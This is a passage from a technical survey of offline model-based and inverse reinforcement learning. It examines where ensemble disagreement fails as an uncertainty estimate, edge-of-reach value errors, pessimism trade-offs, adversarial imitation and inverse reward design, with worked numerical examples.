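The thermostat that heats harder on windy days is an example. Let u be the heating power, from 0 to 1, and let w be 1 on windy days and 0 on calm ones. Suppose the room temperature changes each hour by

real change = 2u − 3w.

The old thermostat sets u to 0.2 on calm days and 0.8 on windy ones, so the log contains rises of 0.4 °C and falls of 1.4 °C. It doesn't contain the wind. Five surrogates that each fit a straight line to a different random sample of the log will all find

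predicted change = 1 − 3u,

which matches every record exactly. At full power on a calm day, all five predict that the room will cool by 2 °C, when it would really warm by 2 °C. Their disagreement is zero, so a penalty on it has no effect at any weight. A policy trained to warm this room would switch the heating off.

Adding networks doesn't help. Suppose each network's error is b + e, where b is the same for all of them and e is independent from one network to the next, with mean zero and variance s². For M networks,

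disagreement ≈ s²

squared error of the average prediction ≈ b² + s²/M.

A larger M reduces only the second term of the error, and b doesn't appear in the disagreement at all.

Unrepresentative data can have the same effect as a missing variable. If a machine's log contains no breakdowns, every network trained on it will predict that the machine never breaks down. A simulator's flaws also pass to every surrogate trained on its output. For example, the members of an ensemble trained on the building simulator BOPTEST would all predict that a heat pump's compressor can run at 0.1 per cent of capacity, far below a real compressor's minimum.

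*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of surrogates for computer-aided engineering, warns that highly correlated networks give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. Mixing network designs should help, but perhaps not much. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about pictures. The correlation between two models' per-question results averaged 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. By the paper's measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

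Disagreement between networks sometimes exposes a flawed simulator. *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) trains several networks on a simulator's output and uses the differences between them to detect that the simulator misdescribes reality. This presumably works best when the flaw makes real observations look unlike the training data, but in the thermostat example every observation looks ordinary.

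### Low-dimensional models: right order, wrong size

For surrogates of measured quantities such as joint angles, disagreement tracks error fairly well. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the surrogate that Li, Krause and Hutter released for the four-legged ANYmal D and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and error over 100-step rollouts. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that disagreement in the same surrogate still tracked error after controlling for differences in difficulty between recordings and for the growth of both quantities as a rollout gets longer.

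However, the estimated uncertainty was far too small. If it were calibrated, about 68 per cent of outcomes would fall within one predicted standard deviation, but Singh found that only 4.6 per cent did. If the errors followed a bell curve, the predicted standard deviation was about 17 times too small. One likely reason is that the five output networks share most of their layers, which limits how much their predictions can differ.

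Singh used a separate correction for each horizon, and even that repaired only part of the mismatch, so no single penalty weight would suit both the early and the late steps of a rollout. Multiplying the weight by 17 would be enough only if the uncertainty estimates were too small by that factor at every step. A stopping threshold set at a percentile of the disagreement on real data is safer in this respect, because it depends mainly on how the disagreement values rank.

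The audit also matters to anyone reusing the penalty weight of 1.0 that worked on the real robot, because Li and colleagues' paper describes the penalty as a variance, but the released code computes a standard deviation. The first author confirmed to Singh that the standard deviation was intended.

The good ranking comes from simulated recordings of one robot trotting on flat ground and never falling, so it offers little evidence about the unusual states that training might push a policy into.

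### Imagined rollouts that return to familiar states

An ensemble estimates the uncertainty of the next step from the current predicted state, but it does not check whether the real system would be in that state. In low-dimensional surrogates, accumulated error usually carries a rollout away from the data, and the networks' predictions begin to diverge. In a surrogate that works from camera images, accumulated error can instead carry the rollout toward the data, where the networks' predictions agree.

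*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the latent surrogate that Dreamer uses. The researchers trained two versions of the surrogate, one with continuous and one with categorical latent variables, on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker move fast. They ran each task with five random seeds. A separate ensemble of five networks learned to predict the next latent state, and the disagreement among their predictions served as the uncertainty estimate. Some of the researchers also developed Infoprop, which relies on disagreement too.

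From each training run, the researchers chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They ran the policy in the surrogate ten times from each state, for 50 steps each time, and used a decoder to convert the latent states into body positions. To get the true positions, they ran the same actions in the simulator from the same starting state.

The predicted positions moved further from the true ones during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. But disagreement stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high and quickly fell to the same low level. When the surrogate received a new camera image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones.

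Berger and colleagues attribute the result to an *attractor* in the latent space, a well-covered region that draws the surrogate's rollouts whether or not the real system would go there. When they plotted rollouts in a two-dimensional projection of the latent space, those from unfamiliar starts joined the routes that most others followed. For comparison, they plotted rollouts from an Infoprop ensemble for a similar running robot, which used measured positions and speeds as the state. The ensemble's rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable, and both error and disagreement were high.

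The surrogate also systematically overestimated rewards in imagined rollouts. Berger and colleagues found this by comparing predicted and actual rewards for the same actions, starting from 1,000 random states in each training run. The bias probably arises because a trained policy's familiar states are mostly ones in which it does well. If the robot stumbles and the surrogate soon returns it to a normal run, the policy learns that stumbling barely reduces its reward, and the low disagreement gives no reason to penalise the rollout.

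Berger and colleagues caution that the two-dimensional plots are qualitative and that the attractor is an observation, not a definitive finding. The measured gap between error and disagreement doesn't depend on those plots, but it could be affected by how the starting states were chosen. States chosen for unusually high disagreement would tend to show less of it later anyway. For the familiar starts, however, the same effect would have made disagreement rise, and it stayed flat while the error grew. The decoder is also imperfect, but its error should be present from the first step, so it can't easily explain the growth in error.

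*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) partly supports this. In DreamerV3, a later version of the system, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 near the training data but only 0.03 under random actions. But a test specified in advance did not establish the full attractor pattern. Combining disagreement with a measure of how close a state is to the training data made the ranking of errors worse in both transfers tested. So there is good reason to distrust disagreement in latent rollouts, but the mechanism remains uncertain.

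The same mechanism can occur without images. The unstable reactor from the discussion of compounding error has a real multiplier of 1.05 without control. Suppose five surrogates have multipliers of 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01. Their predictions of the next temperature then have a standard deviation of about 0.014x. Under the weak control, u = −0.02x, a rollout that uses their average predicts that x falls from 1 to 0.22 in 50 steps, so the standard deviation falls from 0.014 to 0.003. The real x rises to 4.4. Whenever surrogates wrongly predict a return to normal, their error can grow while their disagreement shrinks.

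### When short rollouts fail in a perfect surrogate

Short rollouts introduce an error that would remain even if the surrogate were perfect. It comes from the value function, which has to supply the rewards after the last step. Training adjusts this function by the rule

value of a state and action ← r + γ × value of the next state and action.

Training corrects the estimated value of a state only if some rollout takes a further step from it. Suppose a log covers positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, the policy moves at most one position per step, and each rollout starts from a logged position and lasts five steps. Rollouts can reach position 15 only on their last step, so training uses the value of position 15 without ever correcting it. If the true value is 10, the network's initial estimate is 50, and the discount factor is 0.99, training overestimates the value of going there from position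 10 by 0.99⁵ × 40, or about 38 points. The policy therefore heads for position 15. Because one network estimates all the values, raising the estimate for position 14 also tends to raise the one for 15, and the estimates can climb without limit.

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) call states like position 15 *edge-of-reach* states. To test whether these states matter, they replaced the learned surrogate with the true dynamics on nine standard logs from simulated robots and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged. If surrogate error were the main problem, the policies should have improved.

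The table gives some of the scores, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The first two score columns are for MOBILE, a leading method that penalises disagreement. Under the true dynamics there is no disagreement, so every method of this kind loses its penalty and becomes the same procedure. The last column is for RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose. It trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. At edge-of-reach states the functions differ widely because no training data correct them, so the lowest estimate is usually conservative.

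| Robot and log | MOBILE, learned surrogate | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The paper's description of the failure as complete is accurate for most of the Hopper and Walker2d logs but not for HalfCheetah, where scores fell by at most 22 per cent.

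Two further results suggest that the value function is the cause. Without a penalty, the estimated values on a learned surrogate grew past ten billion. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the rewards in the surrogate stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones. Sims and colleagues also built a small two-dimensional world in which training with 10-step rollouts failed even under the true dynamics. The policy succeeded when they corrected the values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states used in training.

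These results suggest that a policy trained with a disagreement penalty may score well partly because unfamiliar states are often edge-of-reach states too. On three logs, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value functions was between 0.27 and 0.49. Improving the surrogate could therefore make the policy worse, because less disagreement means a smaller penalty and less accidental protection against errors at edge-of-reach states.

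Sims and colleagues acknowledge that surrogates for these benchmarks are unusually accurate, which makes the edge-of-reach problem the main source of error. On harder problems, a team may need to guard against surrogate inaccuracy as well. In their own experiments on camera-based tasks, RAVL worked better when combined with a disagreement penalty.

### The dispute over pessimism

Even when the uncertainty estimate is right, a penalty on disagreement steers the policy away from untried actions, some of which may be better than any in the log.

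*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot-machine arms over 100 rounds. The logged data cover only the first arm, which gives one point half the time. An ensemble's predictions differ about ten times as much for the second arm, so a policy with a sufficiently large penalty on that disagreement always chooses the first and earns about 50 points. Suppose the second arm gives a point either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, with equal probability. A policy that tries it for ten rounds and then keeps the better arm earns an average of 68 points. It earns about 90 in the good case, 40 more than always choosing the first arm, and 46 in the bad case, four fewer.

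NEUBAY treats the ensemble as a *Bayesian belief*, a set of possible worlds with a probability for each. Each rollout uses one randomly chosen network from start to finish. The policy uses the history so far, so it can learn which world it is in, both during a rollout and after deployment. Training maximises the average return over these worlds instead of guarding against the worst one.

Removing the penalty exposes the policy to overestimated values, which Ni and colleagues counter with long rollouts. The value function's estimate at the end of an H-step rollout has weight γ^H. With γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after five steps and 0.007 after 500, so in a 500-step rollout almost all of the predicted return comes from imagined rewards. NEUBAY uses 100 networks and stops a rollout only when their disagreement exceeds its highest level in the log. Rollouts often run for 64 to 512 steps. When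 Ni and colleagues instead stopped rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement, the average score on 12 standard walking and running logs fell from 80.1 to 22.5, because the policy again depended on overestimated values.

On those 12 logs, NEUBAY scored 80.1, close to the best pessimistic method's 83.6. It had the highest average score on seven of the study's 33 logs. It did well on poor logs, such as those from random policies, and on fairly varied ones, but it was among the best methods on only three of the 15 logs with narrow coverage. In mazes that a simulated ant had to cross, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that uses a surrogate.

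The same experiments also offer some support for pessimism. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY left the average on the 12 logs almost unchanged, at 80.4, and raised the score on one hopper log from 54.2 to 105.8. A penalty 25 times as large lowered the average to 57.4, so the evidence is stronger against large penalties than against penalties in general. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical. They also tuned two settings for each log by testing policies in the true environment, which is common in such comparisons but impossible for a team that has only a log.

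*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) keeps pessimism but makes it adjustable. The method takes the k networks in an ensemble that predict the lowest future value and weights each in proportion to exp(−q/λ), where q is the network's prediction. If three networks predict 8, 10 and 14 and λ = 2, the weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The combined value is 8.7, compared with 10.7 for a plain average and 8 for the worst case. A larger λ or k makes the policy less cautious. The paper reports leading results on standard benchmarks, and proves that the combined estimate doesn't exceed the real return by much if the true dynamics are almost certainly among the sampled networks. The proof therefore assumes that the networks don't all share the same error. That assumption fails in the thermostat example, where even the most pessimistic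 of the five surrogates predicts that heating cools the room.

The right amount of caution may also depend on whether the task changes after deployment. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), optimistic policies adapted better when the task changed, while pessimistic ones did better when it stayed the same. The paper's method therefore trains policies with different degrees of caution and selects among them as real data arrive.

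Trying the second arm in the slot-machine example loses a few points, but the equivalent on a walking robot may be a fall that rules out a second attempt. Less pessimism therefore makes sense when the log is poor and mistakes are minor and reversible. For a machine that can damage itself or hurt somebody, the penalty is the better default, even if it somewhat lowers average performance.

### How to notice each failure

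Edge-of-reach errors are the easiest to recognise, because they produce impossible value estimates. If no reward exceeds 5 and γ = 0.99, no value can exceed 5/(1 − 0.99), or 500, so any estimate above 500 is wrong, however accurate the surrogate is. An earlier warning is a value estimate that keeps rising while the average imagined reward stays level. A team with a simulator can also repeat the test by Sims and colleagues on its own problem, training with the simulator in place of the surrogate. If training gets worse, that suggests a problem with the value function.

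A team can detect drift towards familiar states by plotting disagreement and true error together against rollout steps. If error rises while disagreement stays flat or falls, a stopping rule based on disagreement won't stop these rollouts in time. Starting some rollouts from states in which the real system failed also helps. If the imagined robot gets up from a fall that the real one never recovered from, the surrogate is pulling it back towards familiar states. Accurate reward predictions don't rule this out. Vakalis found that reward error stayed small and nearly flat across five sizes of one published surrogate for a simulated cheetah. This held even at the largest size, where the surrogate was worst at predicting the robot's movements and the policy's return collapsed.

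Excessive pessimism keeps a policy close to the actions recorded in the log. If the policy's actions hardly differ from those, the team can lower the penalty weight a little and list the new actions it takes. Somebody who knows the machine can then judge whether any would be dangerous to try.

Errors that all the networks share are the hardest to detect from a log. On recordings the surrogates didn't train on, the team should check whether all the networks err in the same direction, and whether their errors vary with something the surrogate doesn't receive as input, such as the weather or the operator on duty. But the five thermostat surrogates would pass both checks, because they fit every record perfectly. The team would discover that they are wrong only by running trials on the real system and deliberately varying some actions.

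## Using inverse reinforcement learning to stay close to expert behaviour

The models in an ensemble trained on the building simulator BOPTEST would all predict that a heat pump can run at 0.1 per cent of capacity. An operator's records from a real heat pump contain no such setting, so comparing the policy's behaviour with them would expose the error. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses such records to evaluate whole rollouts, whereas behaviour cloning uses them only to copy single actions and can incur a loss that grows with the square of the horizon.

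### A reward that separates, a policy that catches up

IRL has two sides. One searches for a reward function that scores the expert's rollouts above the policy's, and the other trains the policy to close the difference. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as

min over policies π, max over rewards f, of J(expert, f) − J(π, f),

where J(π, f) is the average return of π when f supplies the rewards. The procedure doesn't have to identify the true reward. If the true reward is among the allowed choices of f, and no allowed f separates the two by more than two points, then the policy's true return is at most two points below the expert's.

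Suppose a heating rollout lasts 100 steps. An allowed reward function gives one weight to each comfortable step and another to each step with the heat pump running. Either weight can be positive or negative, and their absolute values add up to at most 1.

1. Run the current policy in the building. The room is comfortable on 60 steps and the pump runs on 20. The expert's records show 90 and 30.
2. Find the reward that separates them most. One point per comfortable step gives a difference of 30, while one point per running step gives only 10, so all the weight goes on comfort.
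3. Train the policy on that reward. It now heats most of the time, with 98 comfortable steps and the pump running on 70.

The policy's largest difference from the expert is now that it runs the heating for 40 extra steps. If the reward responded only to the latest policy, it would switch to penalising running, and the next policy would leave the heating off. Algorithms therefore change the reward gradually. Ren and colleagues' guarantee applies to a random mixture of all the policies from training, though in practice they keep the policy that does best on validation data.

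Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, is a widely used version. A neural network called a *discriminator* learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's, and the policy earns more reward the harder its steps are to distinguish.

### Why the loss can grow linearly

IRL can prevent glaring errors that cloning leaves in place. Cloning trains a policy only on states that the expert reached, whereas IRL runs the policy and scores it on the states it reaches itself. If a mistake at step 10 leaves the house cold for the remaining 90 steps, all 90 lower its score, so training favours actions that avoid the mistake or repair it.

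Let m be the total variation distance between the state-action pairs that the expert visits and those that the policy visits, averaged over the steps of a rollout. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected reward at any step can differ by no more than the distance at that step. Adding up the steps gives

loss ≤ mH.

With H = 100 and m = 0.01, the policy loses at most 1 point. For cloning with an error of 0.01, the corresponding limit is on the order of 0.01 × H² = 100 points, or about 50 with the factor of one half.

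This comparison overstates IRL's advantage because the two errors of 0.01 measure different things. Cloning's error is the chance of a wrong action in a state the expert visited. A policy with that error can drift so far from the expert over 100 steps that m is about 0.5, and 0.5 × 100 is again 50. IRL's advantage is that it reduces m directly, but the bound doesn't show how small m will become. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* likewise cautions that its linear bound for GAIL does not mean GAIL is better overall. In the paper's tests on simulated robots with three expert recordings, cloning fell behind GAIL as the effective horizon grew. With plenty of recordings, cloning was competitive.

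How well this works also depends on which rewards the discriminator can represent. With few recordings, a very flexible discriminator can tell the expert from the policy by chance details of those recordings. A very simple one misses real differences, and if it can only give a constant reward, it finds none. In the same paper's experiments, a moderate limit on the discriminator's flexibility worked better than no limit or a strong one.

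The linear bound is useful only if training can make m small, which depends above all on access to the true environment. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that even when the learner knows the transition probabilities, the worst-case loss from a given number of recordings grows with H^(3/2), which is slower than H² but faster than H. A learner with only limited real interaction may do worse, because the worst-case result in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also applies to learners that interact with the system. Training also needs enough good recordings and a set of allowed rewards that includes something close to the true one.

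Training must also find a good policy for each new reward, which can take an enormous amount of interaction. A maze with 20 two-way forks has about a million routes, and the reward might be at the end of only one. Ren and colleagues point out that the policy needn't be optimal for every temporary reward, because matching the expert is enough. They mix the expert's recorded steps into the training data, which provides examples of good states and reduces the search.

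### When the inner training runs in a surrogate

Millions of rollouts can't be collected from a real house or robot, so the obvious solution is to train the policy in a surrogate. This reintroduces the surrogate's errors, because the policy then learns only from the consequences that the surrogate predicts for its actions.

HyPER, the model-based method of Ren and colleagues, limits compounding errors by running the current policy on the real system in every iteration. It then adjusts the reward, refits the surrogate on equal numbers of policy and expert rollouts, and trains the policy in the surrogate, starting from states in the expert's records. The expert data serve the same purpose as the fixed exploratory data in Ross and Bagnell's procedure. Starting from expert states is easy in a surrogate, whereas nobody can put a real robot into an arbitrary mid-stride position.

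The performance bound shows what the surrogate costs. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the iterations continue, it is

loss ≤ (p + 2√g)H²,

where p measures the error left by policy training and g the error left by fitting the surrogates. With H = 100, g = 0.0001 and perfect policy training, the limit is 2 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 200 points. Rewards in this analysis lie between −1 and 1, so no two returns can differ by more than 200 and the bound rules nothing out. The squared horizon that IRL was supposed to remove is back.

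HyPER nevertheless did well in simulation. On walking and running robots with 64 expert recordings and random disturbances, it and its model-free counterpart HyPE earned the highest rewards. HyPER used 150,000 steps in the true environment, compared with a million for the model-free methods. In a large maze that a four-legged robot had to cross, the earlier interactive methods scored zero, while HyPER did better than behavioural cloning. HyPER matched cloning with about a tenth of the interaction HyPE needed, even though HyPE could also restart from expert states in the true environment.

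A team with only a fixed log can't make these corrections. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) adapts IRL to this case by adding a penalty like MOPO's. The method trains a policy in the surrogate on the current reward minus the penalty, then changes the reward so that the trained policy would make the expert's recorded actions more probable, and repeats both steps. According to a later paper, *BiCQL-ML* (2025), the method also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, to make it more robust.

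The penalty still misses errors that all the surrogates share, as when all five thermostat surrogates predict that heating cools the room. If an expert heats a cold room at full power on a calm day, the reward that best explains this action in those surrogates is one that favours cold. A policy trained on that reward heats cold rooms as the expert does, because the error in the reward cancels the error in the surrogates, but it also turns up the heating in overheated rooms.

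Comparing states as well as actions would at least show that there is a problem. Heating warms the rooms in the expert's recorded data but cools them in the surrogate, so no policy run in the surrogate can match both the expert's actions and the recorded temperatures. If the states still differ when the policy copies the expert's actions exactly, the team should suspect the surrogate.

### Learning the model and the reward on a real robot

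The other way to keep a surrogate accurate is to train it on the real robot. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, did this with a system called MPAIL2. Its demonstrations are camera images of a task, without actions or rewards, and it uses no pre-trained networks. A surrogate learns to predict latent states, and a reward function learns to distinguish pairs of successive latent states in the demonstrations from those in the robot's own experience. At every step, a planner simulates many short action sequences, scores them with the learned reward and a value function, and acts on the best ones. The robot then adds the real outcome to its data, and all the networks update.

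Han and colleagues trained two robot arms from scratch, three times per task. The table gives success rates in per cent, where "best" is the most successful saved version and "last" is the final one. The cloned policy had access to the demonstrators' actions, but MPAIL2 did not.

| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, last | Same method without planning, best | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100 | 62 | 64 | 94 |
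| Pick up and place an object | 82 | 68 | 16 | 12 |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55 | 35 | 4 | 34 |
| Push a block, one fixed camera | 63 | 59 | 29 | 26 |

MPAIL2 learned pick-and-place in under 40 minutes, including resets. In the first few minutes, the robot continued the demonstrated movement after missing the object, as the cloned policy did. After about ten minutes, it had learned to retry the grasp. The demonstrations had no label marking a missed grasp as a failure, but continuing without the object differed from the expert's rollouts and so received less reward. A version without the surrogate or the planner never succeeded on the real robots, and neither did a standard reinforcement learning method that had both rewards and the demonstrators' actions.

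Han and colleagues picked the version in the "best" column after training, using success tests that played no part in training. A team without such tests would deploy the version in the "last" column, which for block pushing is much worse than cloning. The reward keeps changing as the policy improves, so later training can undo earlier gains, and there is still no practical rule for when to stop.

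In additional experiments, planning early in training succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than the policy alone, but the policy did better once the reward had settled. Imagined rewards became less accurate the further ahead the planner looked, so the method depends on short plans and frequent real observations. All the tasks involved one arm at a table and 64-by-64-pixel images, and a restricted workspace kept the robot safe. The results support IRL with a surrogate that is continually corrected with real data, but have little bearing on a policy trained from a fixed log.

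### Experts that the policy cannot match

The guarantees so far mostly assume that some available policy could behave like the expert, which is often false. For example, a human driver understands a hand gesture at a junction, but a car's sensors may not pick it up. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, call such cases misspecified and argue that they make interaction indispensable, because if the policy must make some mistakes, the learner can find out which ones are serious only by trying them.

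Starting training rollouts from the expert's states can do harm when the learner is less capable than the expert. Suppose an expert crosses a ravine on a narrow ledge with ten difficult sections, and a robot with poorer balance gets through each with probability 0.9. The robot completes the ledge about 35 per cent of the time. A longer road would get it across 80 per cent of the time, but the expert never used the road. If every training rollout starts on the ledge, the robot gets as good as it can at crossing the ledge but never learns to take the road.

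Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that starting from expert states can still avoid quadratic growth if, for any reward, local improvements at those states lead close enough to the best overall policy. When that condition fails, they recommend adding starting states from other data, such as less skilled demonstrations, and they report that this helped in simulated control and walking tasks. The added data should cover the states the best achievable policy would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but a log from an earlier controller on the same machine is a reasonable guess, since it contains only states the machine can reach.

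### Imitating the environment instead of the expert

The same adversarial method can train the surrogate itself. A surrogate takes a state and an action and outputs the next state, so it can learn to imitate the real system just as a policy learns to imitate an expert. A discriminator learns to tell the surrogate's rollouts from recorded ones, and the surrogate learns to make them indistinguishable. The discriminator can detect when small errors have carried a rollout into states the real system never reaches, which one-step fitting misses because it only tests predictions from recorded states.

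*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* compares the two kinds of training for rewards of size up to 1. Let k be the surrogate's error and c the largest difference between the policy under evaluation and the one that collected the data, both measured as divergences between probability distributions. The return gap is then at most

one-step fitting: √2·√k/(1 − γ)² + 2√2·√c/(1 − γ)²

adversarial imitation: 2√2·√k/(1 − γ) + 2√2·√c/(1 − γ)².

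At γ = 0.99 and k = 0.0001, the first term falls from about 141 to 2.8. As with policies, the two values of k measure different things, and a small adversarial error is harder to achieve. The second term is a larger problem, and it is the same in both bounds. If c is also 0.0001, that term is 283, more than the largest possible gap of 200. Adversarial imitation therefore gives a much better guarantee for the policy that collected the data, but hardly any guarantee for the new policy the team wants to train. The paper's experiments, on three simulated tasks, measured only the data-collecting policy's return, which the adversarial surrogates predicted more accurately.

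A live test on a shopping site gives some evidence about new policies. For *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built a simulator of customers on Taobao, one of the largest online retail platforms. The policy is the search engine, and its action is a list of numbers that determines how it ranks products. The customer then buys, turns the page or leaves, and the engine earns a point for a purchase. One network generated customers with realistic searches, and a second learned how customers respond through adversarial imitation. The second network was trained on about 400 million records of an engine that ranked products at random for part of the live traffic. Random actions were a good choice because they can't depend on anything missing from the records, unlike the old thermostat's actions, which depended on the wind.

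Shi and colleagues found that a powerful training algorithm could still produce policies that did well in the simulator and badly on the site. Most recorded actions were small in size, so they reduced the reward for large ones:

adjusted reward = r/(1 + ρ·max(size of action − μ, 0)).

With the paper's settings of ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, an action of size 0.51 loses a third of its reward and one of size 1.01 loses half. On the live site, the policy trained with this adjustment always produced more sales than the one trained without it. The adjustment takes little compute and needs no ensemble, but it depends only on an action's size, so a small action of a kind missing from the records incurs no penalty.

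The adjusted policy led to a purchase on 10.1 per cent of the pages it showed, compared with 9.6 and 9.8 per cent for two policies fitted directly to past purchases. Revenue rose by more than 2 per cent. Shi and colleagues could compare only two policies at a time, and they give no margins of error. They also tested how well policies lasted, using simulators built from data collected up to a month later. Purchases fell faster for a policy trained in a cloned simulator, which did worse than random ranking after a month. But these later environments were also learned simulators, not the live site.

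Virtual Taobao offers less evidence about compounding error than its success suggests. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that the engine's actions in Virtual Taobao don't affect the customer's next round of actions, and that the simulator doesn't represent specific products. If so, errors can build up little from one round to the next. The live test shows that a policy can transfer from an adversarially trained simulator to real customers in a task where long rollouts hardly matter.

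### Treating a written reward as evidence

Many teams write the reward themselves, and it can be wrong in situations they never considered. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, just as IRL treats an expert's behaviour. They assume that the designer chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment, and that this reward may be uninformative about what the designer wants elsewhere.

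Let w be a list of weights, one for each feature of the world, such as grass or dirt. Let φ be the amount of each feature that a robot collects when it follows the written reward in the training environment. The probability that w is what the designer really wants is proportional to

exp(β w·φ)/Z(w) × prior probability of w.

Here β is the designer's reliability, and Z(w) corrects for how well other rewards the designer could have written would score under w. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry in φ is zero for every reward, so the evidence leaves the uncertainty about lava's weight unchanged.

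The robot plans for the worst case among rewards sampled from this distribution. Suppose the sampled weights for lava are −5, 0 and 2 per square, and crossing three squares of lava would avoid a detour that loses one point. The worst case for crossing is −15, so the robot takes the detour. In simulated grid worlds, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than those that took the written reward literally, even when nobody had defined a feature for lava. The method worked less well when the robot first had to classify each square as a familiar terrain, because it could mistake lava for the target.

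Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. If the starting state counts as zero, a robot that is unsure about everything else tries to stay where it is. Staying put may be safe for a robot on a lawn, but not for a controller of the unstable reactor. According to *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), designers can take the worst case separately for each state or once for the whole route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the state-by-state version more robust.

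Inverse reward design makes a robot cautious about anything unfamiliar, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as an unexpected hazard. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and it has to solve a planning problem many times. It also takes the transition model as given. A policy that enters new conditions may therefore need both inverse reward design, to handle unfamiliar consequences, and a penalty on disagreement between surrogates, to handle unfamiliar dynamics.

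### Several rewards, and wrong models of the expert

An inferred reward can fit the expert's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. In a more realistic case, an operator turns the heating on at five each morning, either to warm the rooms by seven or to use electricity that is cheap until six. Both explanations fit the records, and choosing the wrong one does no harm while the building and the tariff stay the same. But suppose the operator wants warm rooms and the inferred reward favours cheap electricity. If the tariff changes and the team retrains the policy on that reward, the policy will move the heating to the new cheap hours, even if that leaves the rooms cold at seven.

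More demonstrations help if they come from the right situations. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that risky situations may be rare in ordinary recordings, and they let the algorithm choose where the expert should demonstrate next. An earlier rule chooses starting points from which the expert's actions are hard to predict. It can get stuck where all actions are equally good, because more demonstrations don't make the expert's choice there any more predictable. Bajgar and colleagues instead choose the starting point expected to reveal most about where the current policy loses a meaningful amount of return. Their guarantee requires a finite number of states and full knowledge of the system's dynamics, so in a surrogate it would hold only as far as the surrogate is accurate.

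IRL also needs a model of how the expert's behaviour follows from what the expert wants. A common one makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best return available after that action. With β = 1, an expert would choose an action about 7.4 times as often as one whose Q is two points lower. People also make systematic mistakes. Someone who thinks a room warms faster with the thermostat at 30 °C will set it to 30 °C when they want 21 °C, and an algorithm that assumes good judgement may infer that they want the room at 30 °C.

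In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of the expert can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. When actions are continuous, they can construct such a case for any set of demonstrations. These cases are artificial, however, because the expert's behaviour is changed only at the exact actions recorded in the demonstrations.

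Under a smoothness condition they prove a much better result:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the expert and the model,

where c measures how sharply the expert's behaviour responds to the reward. With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2. The condition roughly requires that, as one part of the reward increases, an action that has become less attractive doesn't become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it. But in grid worlds and a moon-landing game, with both simulated biases and real human players, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

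These results justify some confidence in IRL when the model of the expert is reasonable, but they have two limits. Hong and colleagues assume that the demonstrations identify a single reward, so their results don't address the problem of the operator and the tariff. They also measure error in the reward's parameters rather than in the policy's performance, because in some environments a small difference in reward leads to a large difference in outcome.

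### Mistakes that IRL cannot reveal

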